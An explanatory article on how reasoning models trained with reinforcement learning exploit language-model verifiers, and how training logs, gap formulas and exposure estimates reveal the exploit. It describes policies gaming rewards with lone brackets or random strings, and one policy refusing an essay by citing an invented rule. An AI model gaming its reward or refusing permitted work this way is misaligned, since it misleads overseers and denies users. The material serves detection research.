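# How training curves show a reasoning model exploiting its LLM verifier

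## Reinforcement learning against a model-based verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models to reason. The model attempts questions with known answers, a checker compares each attempt with the reference answer, and training makes accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, traces the name to the open training recipe Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR. Part of its appeal was the belief that such a checker would be hard to cheat.

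The language model being trained is the *policy*. The *verifier* decides whether an answer is correct, which sets the reward. A rule-based verifier is a program that compares the final answer with the reference answer by fixed rules. A model-based verifier, which many papers call an "LLM judge", is a second language model that reads both answers and gives a verdict. Both kinds of verifier make mistakes. If the policy happens to produce a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts, training can reinforce it like any other accepted answer, and the policy then has an *exploit*. Researchers call the general phenomenon reward hacking.

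Training software records a few metrics at every step of a run, and an exploit can change all of them. Interpreting those changes requires some knowledge of what happens during a step.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model. A step runs as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of questions.
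2. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, sampling at random so that the answers differ.
3. The verifier marks each answer 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected).
4. The software turns the marks into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group.
5. The software adjusts the policy's weights. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

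The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the verifier accepts two answers in a group of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts four, the advantages are +1 and −1, so an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when acceptance is rare. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, so a full derivation and a two-word reply get the same advantage per token if the verifier accepts both.

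The formula does not account for whether an answer is correct. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73, and a correct answer that the verifier rejected gets −0.58. Gupta and Joshi cite an idealized analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. They observe that the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1 and conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

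When all the answers in a group receive the same mark, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that these *uniform groups* are most common when a question is very easy or very hard. Eight independent answers to a question all receive the same mark less than 1% of the time if the verifier accepts half of the policy's answers, and about 66% of the time if it accepts 95% of them.

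Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the gain from changing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, typically 20% or a little more. Many runs also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the starting model. Both mechanisms work the same way whether or not an answer is right, so they slow the learning of exploits as well as good methods.

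### Why a language model does the checking

Rule-based checkers take little compute and rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, gives the example of a model answering 45° when the reference answer is π/4. A checker without a rule for units rejects the answer. Checkers also fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or a binomial coefficient with the same coefficient written as a fraction. In the study's tests, they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. Each such rejection gives a correct solution a reward of zero, and a negative advantage if another answer in its group passed. Outside mathematics and code, for instance in medicine or open-ended writing, answers come as sentences and fixed rules are of little use.

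A language model used as a verifier can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and returns YES or NO, which software converts to a reward of 1 or 0. The paper's prompt instructs the judge to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in format, and return NO when a solution is unclear or incomplete. Some model-based verifiers are general-purpose models with a prompt like this, while others are further trained on examples of verification. Generative verifiers write out text, often a chain of reasoning, before deciding, while discriminative verifiers give their decision directly.

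Many runs combine rules with a model-based verifier. In the hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues, rules check each answer first, and the language model checks only the answers that the rules reject. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. But the model can only turn rejections into acceptances, so the policy is rewarded for any wrong answer the model accepts.

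### False positives, false negatives and what a policy can exploit

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones, though there are exceptions in both cases. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker had an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%.

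The harm from verifier errors depends heavily on whether they are random. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers (the false positive rate, FPR) and rejects 10% of correct ones (the false negative rate, FNR). Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. Subtracting the group mean preserves this difference of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. In general, the difference is 1 − FPR − FNR. As long as it is above zero, the average update still points in the right direction but is weaker, though dividing by the standard deviation changes its size somewhat. Random errors therefore mostly slow training, although a slower run can also finish with lower performance if the number of steps is fixed.

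Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that property. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from random errors in this way, and adds that the verifier's false positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training under random noise but can change as the policy changes under systematic error.

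Systematic false negatives push the policy away from the rejected form. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. Those answers still had to be correct to earn a reward, whereas a systematic false positive lets the policy earn a reward for wrong answers.

A policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can produce the feature that triggers the error, and produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a case that did not meet these conditions. The experiment rewarded models for writing programs that passed unit tests (small trial runs with known results), but some of the tests let wrong programs through. These errors were persistent, but each was specific to one task. The amount of reward going to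 wrong programs stayed flat throughout training, and the models still improved on their starting point. Presumably a wrong program that passes on one task does not help on the next. By contrast, a language model that accepts an answer because of its opening phrase may do so on thousands of unrelated questions, so a policy that learns to use the phrase can earn reward on all of them.

An overall false positive rate (FPR) can hide this kind of weakness. If one wrong answer in a thousand consists of a bare opening phrase, and the verifier accepts 80% of those, they add only 0.08 percentage points to the overall FPR. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse completely even though the initial FPR was very low. The FPR on a given kind of wrong answer is more informative.

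### What the training log records

Six quantities carry most of the information about an exploit.

- Verifier reward is the average mark that the verifier gives to the answers sampled at a step. With marks of 0 and 1 it lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of answers accepted.
- Checked accuracy is the percentage of answers that are correct by a check that gives no reward. Papers often call it the oracle reward and put it on a scale from 0 to 1.
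- Response length is the average number of tokens per answer. Each run sets a ceiling, for example 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* and 8,192 in the runs of Huang and colleagues.
- Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are, averaged over the sampled text, in nats per token (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.
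- KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of its starting model, also in nats per token. It starts at 0.
- The share of uniform groups is the fraction of questions at a step whose answers all receive the same mark, from 0 to 1.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the reward-correctness gap as verifier reward minus checked accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same set of answers, the gap equals the share that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected. With a checked accuracy of 60%, an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 5%, the verifier reward is 0.56 and the gap is −0.04. A small, steady gap is therefore normal, and a gap of zero can mean that the two kinds of error cancel out.

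Checked accuracy also takes the most work to obtain of the six. Egashira and colleagues used sums that a program can verify exactly, so they could check every sampled answer at every step. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). A curve built from checkpoints has far fewer points than the reward curve, so it can miss the point where the two diverge. The check itself may also contain errors.

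Software usually estimates KL divergence from the sampled tokens. The estimator in *DeepSeekMath* computes x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The result is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and about 1.31 when the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.9. Two settings affect the curve independently of any exploit. The first is the weight of the penalty on drift, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.01 in the run by Zhao and colleagues, and zero in those by Huang and colleagues. The second is the choice of reference model. One version of GRPO periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, which drops the KL curve back to zero.

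The share of uniform groups can be misleading in a similar way. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more questions until the batch contains none. In such a run, uniform groups have to be counted before the filter, because their share is always zero afterwards.

### What counts as a step

The horizontal axis of nearly all these curves is the training step, which is one pass through sampling, marking and updating. Some papers say "iteration", though in *DeepSeekMath* an iteration is a longer cycle that contains many steps. Steps have no standard size, so "step 100" in two papers may refer to very different amounts of training. Huang and colleagues sampled 8 answers to each of 1,024 questions per step, or 8,192 answers, while Egashira and colleagues sampled 4 answers to each of 64 questions, or 256. Zhao and colleagues used a batch of 128, four answers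 per question and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, instead of GRPO. The number of weight updates per step also varies. *DeepSeekMath* made one per round of sampling, while other runs split the sampled answers into smaller batches and made several.

### A run that goes wrong

Early in a typical bad run, verifier reward and checked accuracy rise together because the policy is getting better at the questions. A few of its many thousands of answers contain no solution, however, and the verifier accepts some of those. Training makes them slightly more common, but for a while they are too few to move any average. Then their share grows quickly, verifier reward rises towards its maximum, and checked accuracy, if anyone is measuring it, levels off or falls. Answers may become much shorter or much longer, depending on what the verifier has been accepting. In the end almost every answer to almost every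 question earns a 1, so rewards within most groups are uniform and little signal remains that could lead the policy back. Someone who watched only the reward would think this was the best run of the series. Anyone who has to stop such a run in time, or work out afterwards which checkpoint is still sound, needs to know when the exploit starts and which logged quantity shows it first.

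## Verifier reward that rises while checked accuracy stalls or falls

The most direct sign of an exploit is a verifier reward that keeps rising after checked accuracy has stopped rising. When both curves describe the same answers, the gap between them depends only on the verifier's mistakes and can be calculated with a short formula.

### How the error rates set the gap

Let a be the share of the policy's answers that are correct. The verifier accepts correct answers at its true-positive rate (TPR, equal to 1 − FNR, which many papers call recall) and wrong answers at its FPR. Adding the two groups of accepted answers gives

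verifier reward = a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR

and subtracting a gives the reward-correctness gap:

gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·(1 − TPR)

Suppose the policy gets 60% of its answers right, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The reward is 0.57 + 0.008 = 0.578, slightly below the accuracy. The policy then learns an exploit. Its accuracy drops to 40%, but the verifier now accepts 80% of its wrong answers, so the reward rises to 0.38 + 0.48 = 0.86.

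The table sets this case beside two that involve no exploit.

| State of the run | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Verifier reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.578 | −0.022 |
| Honest progress | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.764 | −0.036 |
| After an exploit | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.860 | +0.460 |
| Many random errors, early | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.680 | +0.280 |
| Many random errors, late | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.896 | +0.016 |

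The gap between verifier reward and checked accuracy hardly changes when the model's reasoning improves. Random verifier errors make the gap wide early in training, when there are many wrong answers to accept, and it narrows as the policy improves. An exploit widens the gap over time, so the direction of change is more informative than the gap's size at any one point.

Policies seem to improve under random errors of this size. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) injected errors at random, with one run per setting. Raising the FPR from 5% to 50% while keeping the FNR at 5% lowered the peak score on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.878. When both rates were 50%, which makes the verdict a coin toss, the score still peaked at 0.781. The drop of 0.014 should therefore be compared with the difference of about 0.11 between 0.892 and 0.781, rather than with the whole scale.

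### Why the false-positive rate has to be current

The formula is older than language models. Rogan and Gladen published its inverse in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges:

a = (verifier reward − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Measuring the verifier's two error rates before training and using them to convert every reward into an accuracy can't replace an independent check, because the exploit changes the false positive rate (FPR). In the example, the FPR rises from 0.02 to 0.80. The reward after the exploit is 0.86, and the rates from the start of the run give an accuracy of (0.86 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or about 0.90. The true accuracy is 0.40, which the formula returns only with the new FPR.

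The FPR can jump like this without any change in the verifier, because it is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently writes. Suppose the verifier accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of exploits, both before and after the jump. An overall FPR of 0.80 then means that exploits make up about 84% of the wrong answers, or half of all answers. An FPR measured on the starting policy's answers is a poor guide to how often the verifier accepts exploits, because those answers contain almost none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats a related problem in model comparisons, where error rates shared between two models can bias the result or reverse its sign. The same can happen when comparing two checkpoints from one run.

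Correction with current rates is least precise when it is most needed, because the variance of the corrected accuracy grows as 1/(TPR − FPR)². In the example, TPR − FPR shrinks from 0.93 to 0.15, which makes the variance about 38 times larger.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that training makes a model less accurate when this same difference, 1 − FPR − FNR, is negative. After the exploit appears, the overall difference is still positive, at 0.15. But the verifier accepts correct solutions at a rate of 0.95 and the exploit at the same rate, so the difference for the exploit alone is 0, and an exploit earns as much reward on average as a correct solution.

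A reward above the verifier's TPR is a warning sign that can be detected without correctness labels during the run. If the error rates are fixed and the TPR is above the FPR, the reward cannot exceed the TPR even when every answer is correct. So if the verifier accepted 95% of correct answers before training and the reward is now 0.98, at least one rate has changed. The change may be harmless, since the policy may have learned to write its answers in a form that the verifier recognizes.

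### Why the training record cannot settle the question

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows when accuracy falls as verifier reward rises. It assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer. If p is the verifier reward and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q). Over a short stretch of training, accuracy changes by (1 − q) times the rise in p, minus p times the rise in q, so it falls whenever the second term is larger.

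If p = 0.60 and q = 0.10, accuracy is 0.54. A 0.02 rise in reward adds 0.018 to accuracy if q stays fixed, but a three-percentage-point rise in q cancels that gain. The condition depends on the current policy, so it can begin to hold late in training, even after reward and accuracy have risen together for hundreds of steps.

The paper also shows that no monitor that sees only what the training software can log can tell whether all the answers the verifier accepts are correct. Suppose the same verifier gives the same marks in two cases, but every answer it accepts is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Because the marks are the same, the updates are too, and so is everything the software could log, including the gradients and weights.

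In practice, people spot exploits by reading the log. Anyone who sees that the policy answered "{" knows this is not a solution, but they know it from their own idea of what a correct answer looks like, not from the log. A strange curve can justify suspicion, but confirming an exploit takes information about correctness that the verifier did not supply.

### A better verifier on paper, and a worse run

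The best-documented case is the run by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4o provided that information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, on DeepScaleR, a large set of mathematics problems. Their successful hybrid run applied rule-based checks first and then used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, as the verifier. They then tried to improve this verifier by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's.

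On a fixed test set, fine-tuning improved the verifier's judgments of answers that the rules had rejected. Its average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. One would therefore expect the fine-tuned verifier to train a better policy.

For about 450 iterations, the verifier reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close together. Then the reward surged without a matching rise in GPT-4o's score. Towards the end of the run, GPT-4o's score dropped steeply, accuracy on the six test benchmarks also fell, and training collapsed. Most of the answers that fooled the verifier were a single character such as "{" or a long string of random characters. The reward and GPT-4o's score did not diverge in this way in the runs with the original verifier or with rules alone. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) attributes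 this difference to how often each verifier accepts patterns that the policy already produces.

The paper's results table barely shows the collapse, because it lists each run's best checkpoint, and the collapsed run's best checkpoint came before the collapse. That checkpoint scored 55.6%, against 55.0% for rules alone, so someone who read only that row would conclude that the fine-tuned verifier had helped slightly. Reporting the last checkpoint's score too would have shown the collapse.

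Two other datasets showed the same pattern at different points in training. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics set, the curves split at step 400 of 700, and the best checkpoint reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone. The text describes a drop from 58.7 to 55.5, but these are the best results of two separate runs. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, the curves split after about 200 steps and the gap between them reached about 0.2. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 41.4% for rules alone and 36.4% for the untrained model.

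For contrast, Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepScaleR run with xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier that had accepted hardly any of the exploits in their earlier tests.

| Step | Verifier reward | GPT-4o's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 |
| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 0.0030 |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 |
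| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 |

The gap stays below 0.004 and shows no trend, although the reward dips at step 450. Over the same steps, the policy's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rises from 6.9% to 21.7%. This single run does not prove that discriminative verifiers are safe in general, but it shows how close the two curves can stay when the policy is not exploiting the verifier.

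### A fixed and a continually updated verifier

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster collapse. The researchers trained VerifyRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It correctly judged 89.4% of the answers in a standard test set, more than any other verifier they compared, including one six times its size. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, keeping the verifier fixed throughout.

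Around step 120, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and test accuracy fell sharply. The paper reports that average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 54.93% before training to 38.91% at the end. The drop was probably larger, since the five individual scores listed for that run average 29.2%. A second policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, dropped from 38.50% to 24.80%.

Hong and colleagues then updated the verifier during the run. At each training step, a rule-based checker identified a correct solution from the policy, and another language model rewrote it to reach a wrong result. They trained the verifier to score the correct solution above the rewritten one. The reward stayed around 0.5, and the first policy finished at 58.02%, compared with 57.48% when trained with the rule-based checker alone. The updates prevented the collapse but improved on the rule-based checker by only about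 half a point.

A small model that solves about half of its test problems is unlikely to get nearly all its training problems right within 120 steps, so a reward near 1.0 should have aroused suspicion even without a second grader. The reward in the updated run is harder to interpret because the verifier at step 200 differs from the one at step 50. A flat reward can mean that the policy has stopped improving or that the verifier has become stricter. In this case, benchmark accuracy distinguished between the two explanations.

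### Choosing the independent check

A check can be a program, a person or another model, and each makes different errors. It should grade the same answers that the verifier graded, because two separate samples of 1,000 answers would differ by about two percentage points by chance, which would hide the small gaps in the table above. A held-out test graded by the training verifier does not work as a check, because the exploit works there too.

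An exact check is best where the task allows one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access-control policies, which are programs that allow or block a request based on ten of its features. The language model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so software can work out exactly which features matter and score every explanation during training.

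One of their training verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. In training with this verifier, its score ended at 0.940, while the exact score on 96 held-out cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A control trained on the exact score improved to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs, and a run with a language model as verifier stayed level with the control. The verifier that failed was a formula rather than a language model, and how much it hurt the exact score varied between repetitions. But the exact score is free of errors, so scoring errors cannot explain why the two curves diverged.

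#### Rule-based checkers

In mathematics, accuracy is usually measured with a rule-based checker, whose false negatives also create a gap between verifier reward and measured accuracy. In the first example, true accuracy is 60% and the verifier reward is 0.578. A checker that has a recall of 86% and accepts no wrong answers would give a measured accuracy of 0.60 × 0.86 = 0.516. The verifier reward is then about 0.06 higher than measured accuracy, even though the model is not exploiting the verifier.

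The change in the gap is much more informative. If accuracy had really risen from 40% to 60%, the measured gap would have grown from 0.048 to 0.062. After the exploit, checked accuracy is 0.344 and the gap is 0.52. Subtracting a baseline gap measured in the first steps of the run therefore removes most of the checker's error, as long as the checker's recall stays constant.

Recall does vary with the answers, however. Huang and colleagues measured it for three common checkers on answers written by one strong reasoning model:

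| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The paper's average recall of 86% matches the Verl checker's mean over the four mathematics sets. The other two checkers average 92% and 93%. Hong and colleagues tested the same Math-Verify program on a different collection of answers and found a recall of only 63%. Its recall on WebInstruct-Verified was 47%. At that rate, an accuracy of 60% would be measured as 28%, and a run with no exploit would show a larger gap than the exploit produced on that dataset.

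The checker's recall can also drift within a run. Huang and colleagues found it lower on answers from stronger models, so it may fall as the policy improves, and the checker can then cause a slowly widening gap. Reading a few dozen of the answers on which verifier and checker disagree usually shows which one is wrong. Lyu and colleagues tested their own rule-based checker in advance against a blind hand audit. The two agreed on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct answers that the checker rejected because they lacked the required box around the result, an error that cannot hide an exploit.

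Spot checks can track a verifier's error rate during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this for a rule-based verifier by sending a random share of its rejected answers to a small language model and counting how many verdicts the model overturns. For a model-based verifier, it would be more useful to check accepted answers, since those include the exploits.

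### When the check is another language model

Where rules fail, a larger language model often checks the answers. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two human annotators on 1,000 answers and found an agreement of 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But these were ordinary answers by ordinary models, so the comparison cannot show how GPT-4o treats an exploit such as a lone bracket. An FPR measured before training misses exploits for the same reason. Better evidence that GPT-4o works as a check is that the scores it gave fell when the exploits spread.

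A panel of judges gives some protection against any one judge's quirks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) graded medical and scientific answers with both a training verifier and a reference panel, at checkpoints 25 iterations apart. The weaker training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 76–82% of verdicts, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The stronger verifier reduced the gap between verifier and panel but did not eliminate it. The paper describes the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground truth, so the gap measures disagreement between judges.

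Using one model as the standard for another goes back to work on chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can train against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two texts people will prefer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters and supplied the "gold" score. It also labelled the data for smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policies were trained against these proxies.

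The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β·ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. The score returns to its starting level at ln d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far in d, or 7.4 times in KL divergence. Proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores and less decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

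These curves rise and fall smoothly, whereas the runs by Huang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues went well for a long time and then failed quite suddenly. The 2022 design also assumes that the gold model is right, so a policy that fooled both models would look like a success.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They studied open-ended instruction following, which has no reference answer. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used it to generate training data for smaller judges based on Qwen3, some of which reasoned before scoring while others scored directly. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

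With the non-reasoning judges, the curves resembled those of 2022. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, and the gold score dropped. Larger judges raised the gold score's peak and delayed the drop but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, so the runs looked excellent by those two curves. The gold score climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

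The answers were worthless. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, one policy refused, cited a made-up platform rule against essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time.

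A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict whether the gold score would rise or fall when that judge was used in training. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, and 89.7 with written grading criteria, but the gold score fell in both cases. The gold score rose in the runs with a reasoning judge that had 4 billion parameters, although its agreement score was lower, at 85.9.

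The successful judges had all been trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that stage out, the gap between the scores came back. They conclude that access to the reasoning makes a judge more effective. The smaller judge may also have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so that both overrated the same answers. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the gold judge, so its scores are a less independent check than they appear.

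A verifier that holds a reference answer should be harder to fool in this way, because it can compare an answer that refuses the question with the correct result. But the verifiers that accepted "{" had reference answers too. A check by a second model is therefore more convincing when that model comes from another developer, did not help to train the verifier, and has been tested on the suspicious answers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, neither curve showed the problem. The researchers found it by reading the outputs, and it appeared in all of the roughly 100 they inspected.

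## How a rare exploit comes to dominate a run

The verifier in the DeepScaleR run by Huang and colleagues didn't change during training, so it would have accepted a lone "{" at step 1 as readily as at step 450. The curves took a long time to split because the policy at first hardly ever wrote such an answer. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, and it takes many rewarded samples to make a rare answer common.

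### How the share grows

For an exploit to spread, three things have to happen:

1. The policy samples it. A pattern with zero probability never enters a group and can't gain.
2. The verifier accepts it, at least some of the time.
3. It earns more than the average of its group. If every other answer in the group also gets a 1, the exploit's advantage is zero.

The update then makes the exploit slightly more probable, so the next step contains more copies of it, and each accepted copy pushes the probability up again. A step of 256 answers contains only two or three examples of an exploit that makes up 1% of answers, but about 26 once the exploit reaches 10%.

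*Rate or Fate?* expresses this growth as an equation. Its simplest model divides the answers to one question into correct and wrong ones, but the algebra works for any two classes, including exploits and everything else. If x is the exploit's share of the answers, then

rate of change of x = η · [x(1 − x)]² · D

where η is the learning rate and D is the average advantage of an exploit minus that of any other answer. With rewards of 0 and 1, D is the difference between the two acceptance rates divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

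Suppose the verifier accepts the exploit 60% of the time and other answers 20% of the time. The share of answers using the exploit grows about 80 times as fast at 10% as at 1%, and about 520 times as fast at 50%, before it slows again near 100%. The climb from 1% to 10% takes roughly three times as long as the climb from 10% to 90%, and the climb from 0.1% to 1% takes about nine times as long as the climb from 1% to 10%. This is why the curve stays flat for a long time and then rises sharply, even though the verifier and the learning rate never change.

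The equation simplifies training. It treats each question separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them, so reinforcing "{" on one question presumably makes it more likely on others too. Under a variant of the update in the same paper, the equation has no square, which shortens the slow start. A penalty on drift from the starting model pulls the exploit's share back towards its original value, so the share settles below 100%, although it can come very close if the penalty is weak.

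Most of the slow phase doesn't show up in the training log's averages. In the same example, exploits that make up 2% of answers raise the average reward by 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.008, while chance typically moves the average by about 0.025 with 256 answers in a step. By the time half of the answers are exploits, the reward has doubled from 0.20 to 0.40 and checked accuracy has roughly halved.

### Exposure and the first exploit

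Most verifiers have several weaknesses, and a policy may start out producing several of the patterns that trigger them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether they could predict which pattern a policy will exploit first. Their predictor is *exposure*, the starting policy's propensity to produce a pattern multiplied by the verifier's FPR on that pattern. They multiply this by the number of answers per step to express exposure as the expected number of rewarded exploits in each early step.

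Testing this properly requires propensity to vary independently of the FPR. The researchers made three starting policies by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with short strings from 14 known families of exploits. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses so that every family appeared once at each dose across the three policies. They also measured how often each of seven language-model judges accepted each string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems.

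They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps of 256 answers each, without penalizing drift. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, three starting policies and two question sets, one hard and one easy. Nine used three other judges on the hard questions, and three were controls whose starting policy had been fine-tuned on data without exploits. Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 separate questions twice. They defined onset as the first of two consecutive evaluations in which accepted wrong answers from one family had risen by at least five percentage points since the start.

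The policy learned an exploit in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest FPR in 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither, only the highest product of the two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in these runs.

In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure scored 0.974 at separating exploited patterns from unexploited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The FPR alone scored 0.937, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. The FPR alone therefore identified the dangerous patterns well, and exposure was better mainly at picking the first one.

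The study also included the two verifiers from the runs by Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original model it came from accepted it on 13%. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier from all three starting points on hard questions. With the original model, a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92 from only one starting point, and the policy exploited the model only from there. This reproduces the puzzling result that the more accurate verifier led to the worse run.

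#### Estimating the onset step

Higher exposure also brought earlier onset. Across the 12 first exploits, the onset step was close to inversely proportional to exposure (fitted exponent −1.03). These patterns had each collected 234 to 804 rewarded answers before onset. A pattern that starts with twice the exposure reaches a total in that range in about half the time.

For example, suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them follow some pattern, and the verifier accepts that pattern 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewarded exploits per step. If onset takes 500 rewarded exploits, and the rate averages twice its starting value because the pattern is spreading, onset falls near step 80. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs,

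ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 · ln(exposure)

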